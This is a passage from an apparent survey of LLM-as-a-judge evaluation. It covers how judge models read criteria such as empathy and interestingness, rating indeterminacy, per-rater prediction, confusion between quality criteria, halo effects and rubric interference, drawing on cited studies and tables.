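| Attribute | Agreement between judges that chose different winners | Comparisons in which both gave a stable answer | Average size of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 89.6% | 33.7% | 0.27 |
| Interestingness | 87.5% | 32.3% | 0.91 |
| Empathy | 87.5% | 4.5% | 1.62 |
| Friendliness | 83.8% | 17.6% | 0.60 |
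| Elaboration | 82.3% | 36.5% | 0.49 |
| Relevance | 79.2% | 18.8% | 1.32 |
| Coherence | 78.0% | 26.0% | 0.75 |
| Factual accuracy | 64.2% | 14.8% | 1.15 |

Depth had the smallest weight of all 87 attributes, but judges may still respond to it. The list also includes detail level and explanatory depth, which overlap with depth so much that the regression can divide their influence among the three in many ways.

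Surprisingly, judges agreed more often on which reply was more interesting than on which was more accurate. This supports the argument from competent use, since a word without an agreed definition could easily have produced near-random answers. But the high agreement depends heavily on which answers are counted. Among the 19 judges, when two judges chose different winners for a pair of replies, both gave a stable answer in only 22% of attribute comparisons. When Cao and colleagues used only the answers from the first order, agreement fell from 85.9% to 69.5%. Judge models seem to interpret these words similarly in clear cases, but in many other cases they have no stable answer.

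### How judges read "interesting" and "empathy"

Cao and colleagues also asked seven people two or three attribute questions about each of 23 of the pairs. The people's majority answer matched the judges' on 54 of the 55 attribute questions, but on only 13 of the 22 overall choices where people had a majority. The researchers picked these pairs to make the differences between replies easy to see, so agreement on ordinary pairs would probably be lower. Even so, the judges seem to match people much more closely in how they use the attribute words than in which replies they prefer overall.

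Individual cases suggest how a judge model interprets the words. In one, a user asks for a simple definition of inflation. Reply A compares it to blowing up a balloon, while reply B gives a longer textbook definition. Of the 21 judges, 20 consistently found B more informative and none found A more so, but 15 found A more interesting and none found B more so. Their reading of "interesting" here seems closer to vividness than to the factual appeal Ferron and colleagues had in mind.

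In another case, a user writes that all their lamps were stolen in the night and asks how they felt. One reply completes the pun with "de-lighted". The other expresses strong sympathy, lists emotions the user may be feeling, and recommends reporting the theft to the police. All seven people and 19 of the judges found the second reply more empathetic, and nobody chose the first.

This reading treats empathy as expressed concern. If empathy means understanding what the other person is thinking, the first reply is arguably better, since the user is telling a joke and the second reply misses it. People and judge models read the word the same way here, but both would give the wrong ranking to a researcher interested in understanding.

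Agreement on attributes didn't determine which reply was preferred overall. Four people preferred the sympathetic reply and two the pun, while the judges preferred the pun by 13 to 8. When another user greeted the chatbot as the Star Wars character Obi-Wan Kenobi, one reply played along and the other explained that the chatbot was an AI. Of the 21 judges, 18 rated the role-play more interesting and none the explanation, yet 12 preferred the explanation overall. All six people who expressed a preference chose the role-play.

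### Whose usage did the model learn?

Competent speakers can use the same word differently. An advertiser may call a video engaging because people watch it to the end, while a teacher may call a lesson engaging because pupils take part. A judge model has learned from both uses, in proportions that depend on the text its developer collected, not on who will read the replies. Further training on preferences about good answers may change its reading of the word. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models represent human viewpoints unevenly. Agreement among judge models can't rule out such a skew, because models trained on similar text may share it.

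A judge model may also rate text partly by how closely it resembles the model's own style. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 score news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5. On average, it scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher, even when people preferred the writers'. One explanation they suggest is that a model may use the same concept of the criteria when it writes and when it judges. If so, training models on such scores could reinforce that concept. The evidence is limited, because people who compared these summaries hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07).

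Knowing a language well doesn't settle a dispute about which meaning to use. Two people may both understand the word "empathetic" perfectly and still disagree about whether the warm reply to the grieving user or the perceptive one is more empathetic. A judge model that always favours one of these replies gives consistent scores but hides the disagreement. The majority of judges matched the majority of people on 54 of the 55 attribute questions. In the remaining one, a user asks academics about their hobbies and one answers, "Climbing, pottery, knitting, alcohol. Not necessarily in that order." Fifteen judges found this answer funnier than the alternative and none found it less funny, whereas people split three to three.

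Overall preference has a similar problem, because labels in different datasets favor different qualities. Choosing the more verbose reply matched 79% of the labels in one of Cao and colleagues' datasets but only 27% in another, so a judge model can't learn a single meaning of "better" that fits both.

A compromise is to let the judge assess the attributes and people set the weights. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute answers but fitted new weights to part of the labels in each dataset. Average agreement with the remaining labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Much of the gain came from one dataset in which the labels consistently favoured plain replies over elaborate ones. Without it, the average gain was 4.0 percentage points.

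### Hidden meanings in models and people

A team that leaves the definition to the judge model can't read that definition anywhere. It can ask the model to explain a score, but the explanation may not describe what produced the score. Similarly, G-Eval's written steps seem to account for little of its agreement with people. The meaning may also change when the developer releases a new version of the model.

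The usual reply is that human raters also interpret these terms in their own ways. When See and colleagues asked people which speaker was more interesting, some judged by information and others by humour, a difference that scores alone would have hidden. A judge model may be easier to study, since nobody could ask a person 174 questions about each of 50,000 pairs of replies. Cao and colleagues' weights predicted about 82% of the judge models' overall choices, although the weights describe the models' behaviour, not how they reach their decisions.

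This is a good reply to anyone who treats unexplained human scores as a clear standard, but it doesn't make people and judge models interchangeable. If interestingness means a reader's reaction, a reader who reports being bored gives direct evidence of it, while a judge model can only predict it. Unusual readings also tend to average out across a varied group of raters, whereas a single judge model's unusual reading affects every score it gives, including those in other projects.

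## The view that several readings should be kept

Whether an aspect is defined in writing or left to the judge model's own usage, each score ends up with one meaning. Some researchers object that certain aspects have several legitimate meanings, so a single score loses information. For example, an average empathy score of 3 may come from raters who all found a reply middling, or from a group in which half gave it a 5 for its insight and half gave it a 1 for its coldness. The reply needs improvement in the first case, but in the second someone has to decide which raters to please.

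The objection holds only if both halves of the divided group use the word correctly. If one half has misunderstood it, correcting them loses nothing.

### Is empathy an essentially contested concept?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some disputes about words never end even though nobody involved is confused. His examples include art, democracy and social justice. Two people can know the same facts about a country and still disagree about whether it is democratic, because one cares more about elections and the other about equality. Gallie called such a term an *essentially contested concept*. "Essentially" means that the dispute concerns the core of the concept, whereas disputes about a vague word like "tall" concern only borderline cases.

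Gallie set out seven conditions, two of which the second row below combines. The verdicts are a matter of judgment.

| Condition | Empathy | Interestingness |
|---|---|---|
| The word praises something | Usually | Usually |
| It covers a complex whole, whose parts people describe and weigh differently | Yes: understanding, shared feeling, concern | Partly: novelty, clarity, relevance to the reader |
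| Its use can change with circumstances | Yes: chatbots raise the question of whether words can be empathetic with no feeling behind them | Yes |
| Each side knows that others dispute its usage, and defends its own | Often among researchers, probably seldom among raters | Rarely |
| All sides trace the concept to a shared example | Doubtful | No |
| The dispute improves people's understanding of that example | Possibly | No |

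Empathy fits fairly well, except that it has no obvious example that everyone accepts. Its rival meanings may therefore be separate concepts that share a name. One way to check is to name each meaning separately and see whether people still disagree. Suppose two people agree that the warm reply to the grieving user expresses more concern and the perceptive one more understanding. If they stop arguing about which is "really" more empathetic, the word was only ambiguous, and two scores would solve the problem. If they keep arguing, they disagree about what matters most in responding to grief, which new names won't settle.

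The view that several readings should be kept fits interestingness poorly. If a cat owner finds a fact about lactose interesting and a vet finds it dull, they don't disagree about what the word means, since each can accept that the other is right about their own reaction. The evaluator needs to know who the reader is. There is still a case for keeping several scores, but they would be for different readers rather than different meanings of "interesting".

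The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a related distinction between a concept and a *conception*, which is a particular account of that concept. A parent who tells children to be fair appeals to the concept and leaves them to work out hard cases, while one who tells them to divide everything equally gives them a conception. Prompting a judge model only for an empathy score is like telling children to be fair, except that the conception the model applies usually stays hidden.

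### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases where a model processes a word with several legitimate interpretations and adopts one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally negotiate its meaning. They use "ambiguity" broadly, to include vagueness.

People and institutions settle meanings all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does so. A model is cheap and always available, so one tendency can affect a huge number of decisions. People are also more likely to treat a model's answer as final, whereas they tend to think about another person's answer. And an institution, such as a court interpreting a statute, usually has identifiable authors, recorded reasons and a way to appeal.

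The difference in scale clearly applies to benchmarks. The other two differences are weaker there, because researchers often treat human scores as final too, and a crowd worker's score of 3 for fluency comes without reasons and cannot be appealed. Replacing crowd workers with a judge model therefore loses less deliberation than replacing a court with one would.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to a choice of meaning only when it causes one of nine harms. They connect the first four below directly with judge models. The last two come from their wider discussion and also fit benchmarks well.

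| Harm | What it could look like in an empathy benchmark |
|---|---|
| Displacement of interpretive authority | The judge model's developer has more influence over the meaning of empathy than the benchmark's users |
| Deliberative closure | The research team never argues about hard cases, so it misses chances to improve its rubric |
| Normative smuggling | A preference for warmth over insight looks like a neutral measurement |
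| Loss of residuals | A reply that fits no score level gets a 3, just like an ordinary mediocre reply |
| Interpretive lock-in | Other researchers reuse the scores as correct labels, along with the judge's reading |
| Monoculture | Many benchmarks use similar judges, and other readings disappear |

Two of the remaining harms, weaker learning and a lower tolerance for ambiguity, concern people who rely on models to think for them, and have little to do with benchmarks. The taxonomy is a conceptual argument with examples and includes no estimate of how common or severe any harm is.

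Written rubrics can also reduce several readings to one. OpenAI proposed a detailed rubric for detecting political bias in ChatGPT's answers, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that it relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which political traditions understand differently. The judge model still has to choose a meaning for these terms.

This view also changes how to interpret agreement between judges. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a panel of judge models applied principles that Anthropic had written for training its models. In 85% of scenarios, the judges disagreed about what benefits humanity. The researchers who ran the experiment treated the disagreement as a defect and tried to reduce it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it reflected several reasonable moral positions, and that unanimity might have been more worrying because it would have hidden them.

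In one remedy they describe, a content-moderation system gives a model several paraphrases of the same policy and, if the verdicts differ, sends the case to the people who write the policy. A benchmark could use the same procedure to flag replies whose empathy score depends on how the criterion is worded.

### When more than one label is right

Most tests of judge models require each rater to choose one label per text. Researchers combine these choices into a single "gold" label, often by majority vote, and count how often the judge model matches it. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that this method can favour the wrong judge when the instructions don't single out one correct label, a problem they call *rating indeterminacy*. They propose asking each rater for a *response set* instead, which contains every label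 the rater thinks could reasonably apply.

This example adapts one of theirs and corrects an arithmetic slip. A hundred people rate one reply, and two judge models rate it a hundred times each. When both labels seem reasonable, people who have to choose pick "not interesting", while the judge models output "interesting".

| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "interesting" is reasonable | 40 | 0 | 40 |
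| Only "not interesting" is reasonable | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Both are reasonable | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| **Says "interesting" if forced to choose** | **40** | **40** | **50** |
| **Accepts "interesting"** | **50** | **40** | **50** |
| **Accepts "not interesting"** | **60** | **100** | **60** |

With forced choices, judge A matches people perfectly and judge B is off by ten. Yet judge B interprets the reply exactly as people do, and judge A never finds "interesting" the only reasonable label. Comparing the shares that accept each label gives the opposite result:

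error of A = (0.40 − 0.50)² + (1.00 − 0.60)² = 0.17

error of B = (0.50 − 0.50)² + (0.60 − 0.60)² = 0

The choice of judge matters if a website promotes replies that at least half of people would accept as interesting. The website would promote this reply if it relied on people's ratings or judge B's, but not if it relied on judge A's. The threshold is a policy decision, and a stricter website could set it at 80%.

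Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including SummEval's fluency ratings. Each model answered in both formats, ten times per item. The models differed greatly in how they resolved indeterminate cases. When a model chose a negative label for fluency, the probability that it would also accept the positive one ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

Those differences affected which judge looked best. GPT-3.5 Turbo came first for fluency on one measure of how closely a judge's forced choices matched people's. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet best estimated the share of summaries that were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead increased the error in that estimate by 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1.

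These results depend on how often raters would have accepted a second label. The existing datasets contain only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume this rate. They tried a range of values, and assumed zero in the fluency example. The experiment therefore shows that forced choices can mislead, but not how often real raters find two labels reasonable.

The simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined option for indeterminate cases, such as "maybe" or "tie". Where this isn't possible, researchers can collect response sets. To reduce the work, they can collect both kinds of answer for only a small sample and use these pairs to correct the rest. With 100 pairs, the judges chosen this way were almost as good as those chosen with complete information.

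The method needs a fixed list of labels, so it can't handle a score from 0 to 100. It also needs more raters than many datasets have. One to three ratings per text are too few to capture the range of readings, and Topical-Chat, for example, has three per reply.

### Predicting each rater separately

Response sets record which readings exist but not who holds each one. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, try to predict how each rater will score a text. They note that reasonable raters may like different qualities, combine them differently, or use the scale differently.

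Their raters evaluated conversations in which a chatbot helped with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The rubric had a question about overall satisfaction, on a scale of 1 to 4, and eight narrower ones on matters such as naturalness, conciseness and the quality of citations. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 answers each of the nine questions separately, and the researchers record the probability it gives to every possible answer.
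2. A small neural network takes all these probabilities and predicts the probability of each answer from a particular rater.
3. The predicted score for that rater is the probability-weighted average, as in G-Eval.

The network's weights have the form W + Wₐ, where W is shared by all raters and Wₐ is specific to rater *a*. If GPT-3.5 rates a conversation as concise but badly sourced, the network could predict a score of 3.4 for a rater who values brevity and 2.1 for one who checks citations.

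Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings that 24 professional annotators gave to 250 simulated conversations. For the main test, 13 of the annotators talked to the chatbots themselves and rated 223 of these real conversations. The error below is the root mean squared error, which penalizes large misses heavily. The correlation is Pearson's, which uses the scores instead of their ranks.

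| How the satisfaction score was predicted | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's answer to the satisfaction question | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| The same answer, adjusted for each rater | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| All nine answers, with the same weights for every rater | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| All nine answers, with weights for each rater (the full method) | 0.422 | 0.350 |
| The full method, plus the rater's own answers to the eight narrower questions | 0.289 | 0.717 |

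The full method had an error of 0.422, less than half that of the unadjusted judge, GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was a weak baseline, though, because its error was higher than the 0.82 obtained by predicting the average training score for every conversation. Without weights for individual raters, the full method's error rose to 0.601.

The reported errors and correlations seem inconsistent. On the simulated conversations, the constant guess again had an error of 0.82, while the full method had an error of 0.396 and a correlation of 0.401. If the full method's error and correlation were calculated on the same ratings, a correlation of 0.401 would imply an error of at least 0.75. The twofold reduction in error should therefore be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

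The last row of the table suggests that the method is weakest at predicting raters' answers to the narrower questions. GPT-3.5's predictions had a correlation with people's answers of only 0.06 for conciseness and 0.03 for redundancy, although a rater's own answers predicted that rater's satisfaction fairly well. A newer judge model might do much better.

The method can't personalize its predictions for a new rater, because the network needs examples from each rater. The annotators had rated an average of about 31 simulated conversations each. Satisfaction with technical help is also a less disputed notion than empathy, so success here is only indirect evidence that the method could represent competing readings of an aspect.

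### Benchmarks need a ranking

A developer choosing between two chatbots may prefer one empathy ranking to five. If one chatbot is warmer and the other more understanding, that ranking has to weight the two qualities, and leaving the weights unstated brings back the problem of undeclared trade-offs between criteria.

Evaluators who keep several readings can still rank chatbots. They can score each reading separately, then combine the scores using a published rule. If one chatbot leads on every reading, the choice of rule doesn't change which one comes first. Otherwise, readers can see which meaning of empathy decided the winner and substitute the one they prefer.

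This reply seems right for empathy, where the choice of meaning can reverse the ranking. It is less persuasive for aspects such as spelling, where nearly everyone means the same thing and the extra ratings would mostly waste money.

### Error or a different reading?

Annotators get tired, skip instructions and press the wrong button. If every disagreement counts as a legitimate reading, then careless answers count as legitimate too.

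Guerdan and colleagues address this by separating three influences on people's answers:

forced choices = F × E × θ

Here θ is the distribution of response sets that raters would give consistently when working carefully. E describes their mistakes, and F describes how they pick one label when several seem reasonable. Only θ contains the differences in interpretation that, on this view, should be kept.

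A single round of ratings can't separate careless mistakes from different readings of a word. Suppose 90 of 100 people call a reply interesting and ten don't. Perhaps all 100 read the word the same way and one in ten slipped, or the ten dissenters may read it differently. If everyone is asked again, only about one of the ten should dissent a second time if the slips are random, whereas nearly all ten should if they have a stable reading of their own.

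Guerdan and colleagues did not collect repeated ratings. In their main experiment they assume that raters make no slips, and in their full model they assume that all raters slip at the same rate. In simulations, slips that favoured one label caused large errors in estimates of how many texts had a given quality. These slips affected the ranking of judges less than forced choices did, partly because all the judges were compared with the same faulty human ratings.

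LLM-Rubric deals with error less directly. Hashemi and colleagues removed a few ratings after quality checks, then tested the network on conversations it had not seen. Raters' random slips don't carry over to new conversations, so weights for individual raters can improve predictions there only if they capture the raters' stable habits.

But much of what looks like a rater's stable view of quality may only be a habit in using the rating scale, such as scoring harshly. Hashemi and colleagues tested a version that used raters' own answers to the narrower questions but had no weights for individual raters. Correcting only for how each person used the satisfaction scale lowered this version's error from 0.389 to 0.302, close to the fully personalized version's 0.289. It also raised the correlation from 0.582 to 0.650, about halfway to the fully personalized version's 0.717.

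Consistency also does not make a reading legitimate. A rater who believes that 1 is the best score will repeat the mistake every time, and a network could learn to predict it. Asking raters for their reasons would expose that mistake immediately. If a rater instead gives the perceptive reply a low empathy score because it offers no comfort, other people can recognize the reason even if they would have scored the reply differently.

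## Do judge models keep aspects apart?

Scoring each reading of empathy separately helps only if a judge model can score warmth without being influenced by insight, spelling or length. Detailed rubrics depend on the same ability. If every score mostly reflects one overall impression, the five scores from a benchmark with five aspects give little more information than one.

### Damaging one aspect at a time

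Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, suspected that GPT-3.5 was confusing aspects when it scored SummEval's summaries. Its scores for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency were much more alike than the human experts' scores. Sometimes its scores for one aspect matched people's ratings of a different aspect better than their ratings of the same aspect. GPT-4's scores matched people's more closely (average Pearson correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.52 for GPT-3.5), yet it seemed to confuse the aspects even more. Some of GPT-3.5's written analyses also suggested confusion, because they commented on aspects that the prompt hadn't asked about.

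To test this directly, the team took good texts, damaged one aspect at a time, and compared the scores before and after. The score for the damaged aspect should fall, and scores for unrelated aspects should stay the same.

They arranged 11 aspects in a tree. Overall quality divides into readability, which concerns the text itself, and adequacy, which concerns its match with the source. Readability covers coherence, simplicity and fluency, and fluency includes grammaticality. Adequacy covers informativeness and faithfulness, and faithfulness includes non-hallucination (adding nothing that can't be verified against the source) and non-contradiction. Damage to one aspect can lower the scores of the aspects above it, so spelling mistakes should reduce grammaticality, fluency, readability and overall quality, but not informativeness.

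The team designed 18 kinds of edit. One of their texts summarizes a conversation in which Josh can't decide which tablet to buy, Brian says other brands are better than Apple, and Josh plans to call him after work. To damage coherence, they moved the last sentence to the beginning. For non-hallucination, they added that Brian has extensive experience reviewing gadgets. For non-contradiction, they made Apple the best brand and had Josh avoid Samsung "at all costs".

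Hu and colleagues applied each of 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 texts, including summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. GPT-4 had written or improved most of the originals. It also produced 14 of the 18 kinds of edit from handwritten examples, and simple rules produced the other four. The judge model received one text and one criterion at a time, wrote a short analysis, and gave a score from 1 to 5. Hu and colleagues averaged ten such scores.

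Each aspect had five definitions: a default, a simplified version, a detailed version that listed possible faults, one that described every score level, and one that only restated the name, such as "whether the target is fluent".

Forty human annotators checked the effects of the edits by comparing the original and edited texts side by side and deciding which was better on a given criterion. They made 23,040 judgments, covering every edit and every wording for only four source texts. Their pooled judgments matched the expected effects in 94.4% of cases when they had the detailed definitions and 76.8% when they had only the names. People could therefore distinguish these aspects fairly well once they knew what the names meant.

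### The scores that fell

The table shows the average fall in GPT-3.5's scores for five of the edits, with the detailed definitions. The originals scored close to 5, so the largest possible fall is about 4. Bold marks the aspect each edit was designed to damage.

| Edit | Fluency | Coherence | Grammaticality | Informativeness | Non-hallucination | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
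| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | **3.65** | 0.61 | 0.48 | 1.22 |
| Sentences reordered | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Sentence deleted | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.02 | **0.11** | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Unsupported details added | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.23 | **2.17** | 1.18 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 2.52 | 3.41 | **3.68** |

Conflicting facts reduced the non-contradiction score by 3.68, as they should, but they also reduced fluency by 2.80 and grammaticality by 2.78. The summary that tells Josh to avoid Samsung is as grammatical as the original, and someone who hadn't read the source would find little wrong with it. Conflicting facts also reduced coherence by 2.91, while putting the sentences in the wrong order reduced it by only 0.15. A developer using these scores to improve coherence would mostly remove factual errors.

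GPT-3.5 kept the aspects apart better with some other edits. Adding unsupported details lowered the non-hallucination score by 2.17 and the fluency score by only 0.27. Spelling mistakes lowered every score, but lowered grammaticality and fluency most. Some of the smaller falls may be reasonable, since misspelt words can make it harder to see how sentences connect. It's harder to explain why a misspelt summary should be scored as containing less information.

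The low sensitivity to reordering and deletion is less conclusive because GPT-3.5 scored each text separately, which makes small differences easier to miss, whereas people compared the two side by side. Like GPT-3.5, the annotators mostly failed to penalize repetition, even though the detailed definition of fluency mentions it. They also thought, contrary to the tree, that conflicting facts damage non-hallucination, so Hu and colleagues didn't count the fall of 3.41 as an error. None of this explains why GPT-3.5 would rate a text as less grammatical because it contains a factual contradiction.

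GPT-4 detected more of the intended damage than GPT-3.5. Deleting a sentence lowered its overall quality score by 0.77, compared with 0.10 for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 also changed unrelated scores more, especially after grammatical errors and contradictions. Prometheus, an open model trained for evaluation, did worst on both measures. A stronger judge can therefore detect more faults and still lower scores for aspects that those faults don't affect.

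### Definitions and instructions that made little difference

GPT-3.5 gave similar scores with all five forms of definition. Its scores for different aspects were more alike when it was given only the aspects' names. Detailed definitions made the intended falls in score somewhat larger but didn't reliably reduce the unintended ones.

Hu and colleagues then removed the criterion or replaced it with the single word "Aspect", and the scores still depended heavily on grammar and contradictions. This suggests that the model applies a default standard of quality, which the named aspect only partly overrides. Definitions did matter for aspect names that evaluators rarely use, such as non-hallucination.

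They also tried several remedies. Instructing the model to rely only on the given criterion brought slight and unstable improvements. They also had the model list relevant errors before scoring, check its own evaluation for irrelevant considerations, or read the definitions of the other aspects. Some remedies helped a little, but none helped much in every case.

These results are a problem for the first two views about who should supply the meaning. People who want written definitions face the risk that the model won't follow them. Those who trust the model's own understanding of words have to explain why it treats agreement with the source as part of being "grammatical". But the experiment covered only three models, all of them now old.

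### Criteria that rise and fall together

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (*When Judgment Becomes Noise*, 2025) found an even more extreme pattern on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which judge models compare chatbots' answers to 500 difficult user requests with a baseline model's answers. The judges in the study were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. They rated each answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict, all in a single response. The prompt included an instruction not to mix the criteria, but the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was still above 0.93.

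A mix of weak and strong chatbots can produce these correlations even when the judges can tell the criteria apart. One set of chatbots in this study ranges from GPT-4 to opt-125m, a 2022 model with only 125 million parameters, whose answers are likely to be less correct, less complete and worse written than GPT-4's.

The criteria's definitions also overlap. Correctness includes following instructions about style and formatting, which a judge could reasonably count under style too. The definitions of correctness and conciseness both say that short answers typically score higher. Feuer and colleagues had no human scores for the same answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.93 is due to judge error.

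People's ratings of different aspects can be correlated for good reasons. In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), readers' ratings of a story's coherence and its fairness to the reader had a correlation of 0.65. The two qualities should be related, because a reader can hardly work out a mystery if its events don't fit together. Readers also rated real stories above generated ones on both, which raises the correlation further. A general liking for a story can't be the main explanation, because it would tend to raise ratings of surprise too, and those were slightly lower for stories that readers found fair (a correlation of −0.13).

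Feuer and colleagues also asked whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its scores on the five criteria. They fitted a regression:

overall = β₀ + Σ βⱼ × criterionⱼ + error

They then measured how much of the variation in the verdicts remained unexplained when the regression also allowed for curved relationships and interactions between criteria. The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning, and as much as 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without it. They interpret this as judges failing to apply the rubric.

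However, the prompt told the judges to reconsider the weights for each task. A judge that weighted correctness heavily for a maths question and style heavily for a poem would be following instructions, but a regression with one set of weights would fit its verdicts badly. But changing the weights matters little if an answer's five scores are nearly the same. The very high correlations may therefore mostly reflect differences between chatbots, while much of the unexplained variation comes from individual answers. When run without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-32B also gave no usable verdict in about 13% to 17% of cases, and the analysis counted these as no preference.

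### How to measure halo

Human raters are also prone to the halo effect, where one impression influences several scores. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, trace the evidence back to Thorndike's 1920 work. Measuring the effect requires separating it from the real tendency of good texts to be good in several ways.

One way to measure halo is to predict each score and study only the prediction errors. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used this method to audit 12 judge models that scored student essays. A statistical model estimates how good each essay is, how severe each evaluator is and how hard it is to score well on each aspect, then predicts a score for every combination of essay, evaluator and aspect. The *residual* is the actual score minus the predicted one, adjusted for how much scores normally vary. Halo is the average correlation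 between the residuals for different aspects.

Suppose an essay is predicted to score 3 for both grammar and argument, but a judge gives it 4 for both. Another essay is predicted to score 4 for both, but the judge gives it 3. The judge's errors are +1 on both aspects of the first essay and −1 on both aspects of the second. If the two errors keep moving together over many essays, the judge probably forms a general impression that affects both scores, which is called a halo effect. If the judge's errors on grammar don't help to predict its errors on argument, it shows no halo effect, even if good essays get high scores for both.

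The correlations are much lower after the adjustment. On Portuguese exam essays with five aspects, the average correlation ranged across the judges from 0.48 to 0.79 for raw scores and from 0.15 to 0.49 for residuals.

Whether this is more halo than trained people show depends on the comparison. Sunkavalli first compared the judges' scores on the Portuguese essays with people's scores on English ones, and the judges' average halo was higher (0.26 against 0.15). He then had the judges score the same English essays on the same aspects as the people, which reversed the result:

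| Essay set | Judges' median halo | Judges' range | The two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone person in either set. Sunkavalli concludes that no credible evidence shows excess halo in judges, but he considers the question unresolved, partly because he added the second comparison after seeing the first result.

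Another reason for caution is that the halo measured for the same people depended on whose scores were used in the predictions. It was between 0.00 and 0.26 with only human scores, but between 0.36 and 0.59 when the judges' scores were added. Each essay had scores from 11 judges and two people, so the judges' scores probably dominated the estimate of how good it was. If a person saw merit in an essay that the judges missed, that person's scores for several aspects would all exceed the predictions, and the method would count this as halo.

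### When a judge scores several criteria together

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties by keeping the text fixed and changing only how the judge scores it. In a further test, Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each aspect in a separate call. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. The essays were the same in both conditions, so real connections between writing skills can't explain the difference.

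One likely cause is that language models choose each new word based on the text so far, so the score a judge gives a summary for fluency can affect the score it then gives for coherence. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) describes this as anchoring. When GPT-4 wrote scores for all four SummEval aspects in one output, scores for different aspects had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for people. Changing the position of coherence in the list also changed the coherence scores.

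Other criteria can affect a score in more complicated ways. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces the term *rubric interference* for cases where the verdict on one criterion depends on which others the judge evaluates with it. Without interference, a judge M that evaluates a conversation c would give the same verdict on criterion r for any two sets of criteria, R and R′, that contain it:

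M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

The paper tests this by comparing a criterion judged alone with the same criterion judged in a full list, comparing shorter lists with longer ones, changing the order of the criteria, and adding irrelevant criteria from other conversations. On HealthBench's medical checklists, Qwen3-32B gave 88.7% of criteria the same verdict alone as in the full list. But all the verdicts on a checklist matched in only 36% of conversations.

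The second figure sounds worse than it is, because long checklists give a judge many chances to change a verdict. If each of ten verdicts has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten will stay the same about 30% of the time. But ordinary randomness doesn't explain the changes, since repeated evaluations with different random seeds agreed at least 98% of the time.

Criteria interfered with each other more when the judge scored more of them together. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with scores from 0 to 4, the average gap between the scores Qwen3-32B gave when it judged criteria separately and when it judged them together rose from 0.20 with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Adding irrelevant criteria also changed the model's verdicts.

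Interference between aspects can push their scores apart, the opposite of a halo effect. In one example, a chatbot fills in a blank in a sentence about business ethics with a plausible but imprecise term. Qwen3-14B gave the answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it judged them separately. When it judged them together, along with readability, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2. The judge may have contrasted the criteria, rewarding the answer on one and penalizing it on the other. Checking only for high correlations between scores would miss this effect.

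The paper also trains judges to keep their joint verdicts close to their separate ones. For Qwen3-32B, the share of answers whose joint and separate scores matched on all three criteria rose from 41% to 59% on FLASK, the set of general instructions that the business-ethics example comes from. The same model didn't improve on HealthBench.

Judging criteria separately does not always improve the verdicts. Before the training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 72.9% of HealthBench verdicts when it judged criteria separately and 77.3% when it judged them together. Qwen3-32B agreed slightly more often when it judged them separately (83.0% against 81.5%). According to the paper, a related criterion can sometimes provide useful context. For example, a judge that has just checked whether a reply recommends a dangerous dose may be better able to judge whether its advice is appropriate.

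The most recent comparison suggests that the choice often matters little for accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both ways on nine sets of human judgments, including the *USR* dialogue ratings. They reached the same main conclusions either way about whether cheaper classifiers can replace these judges and whether the classifiers and judges make the same errors. They didn't measure halo, so the scores for different aspects may still have moved closer together.

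Feuer and colleagues found that scoring each criterion separately changed the scores considerably but largely preserved the ranking of chatbots. They infer that joint scoring did not cause the problems they observed. That inference is too strong for the correlations between criteria, because a ranking can stay the same while the scores for different criteria move apart. But separate scoring doesn't prevent all confusion between aspects, since Hu and colleagues' judges still confused them when shown only one criterion at a time. Separate calls keep other criteria out of the prompt, but the model's default standard for good text can still affect each score.

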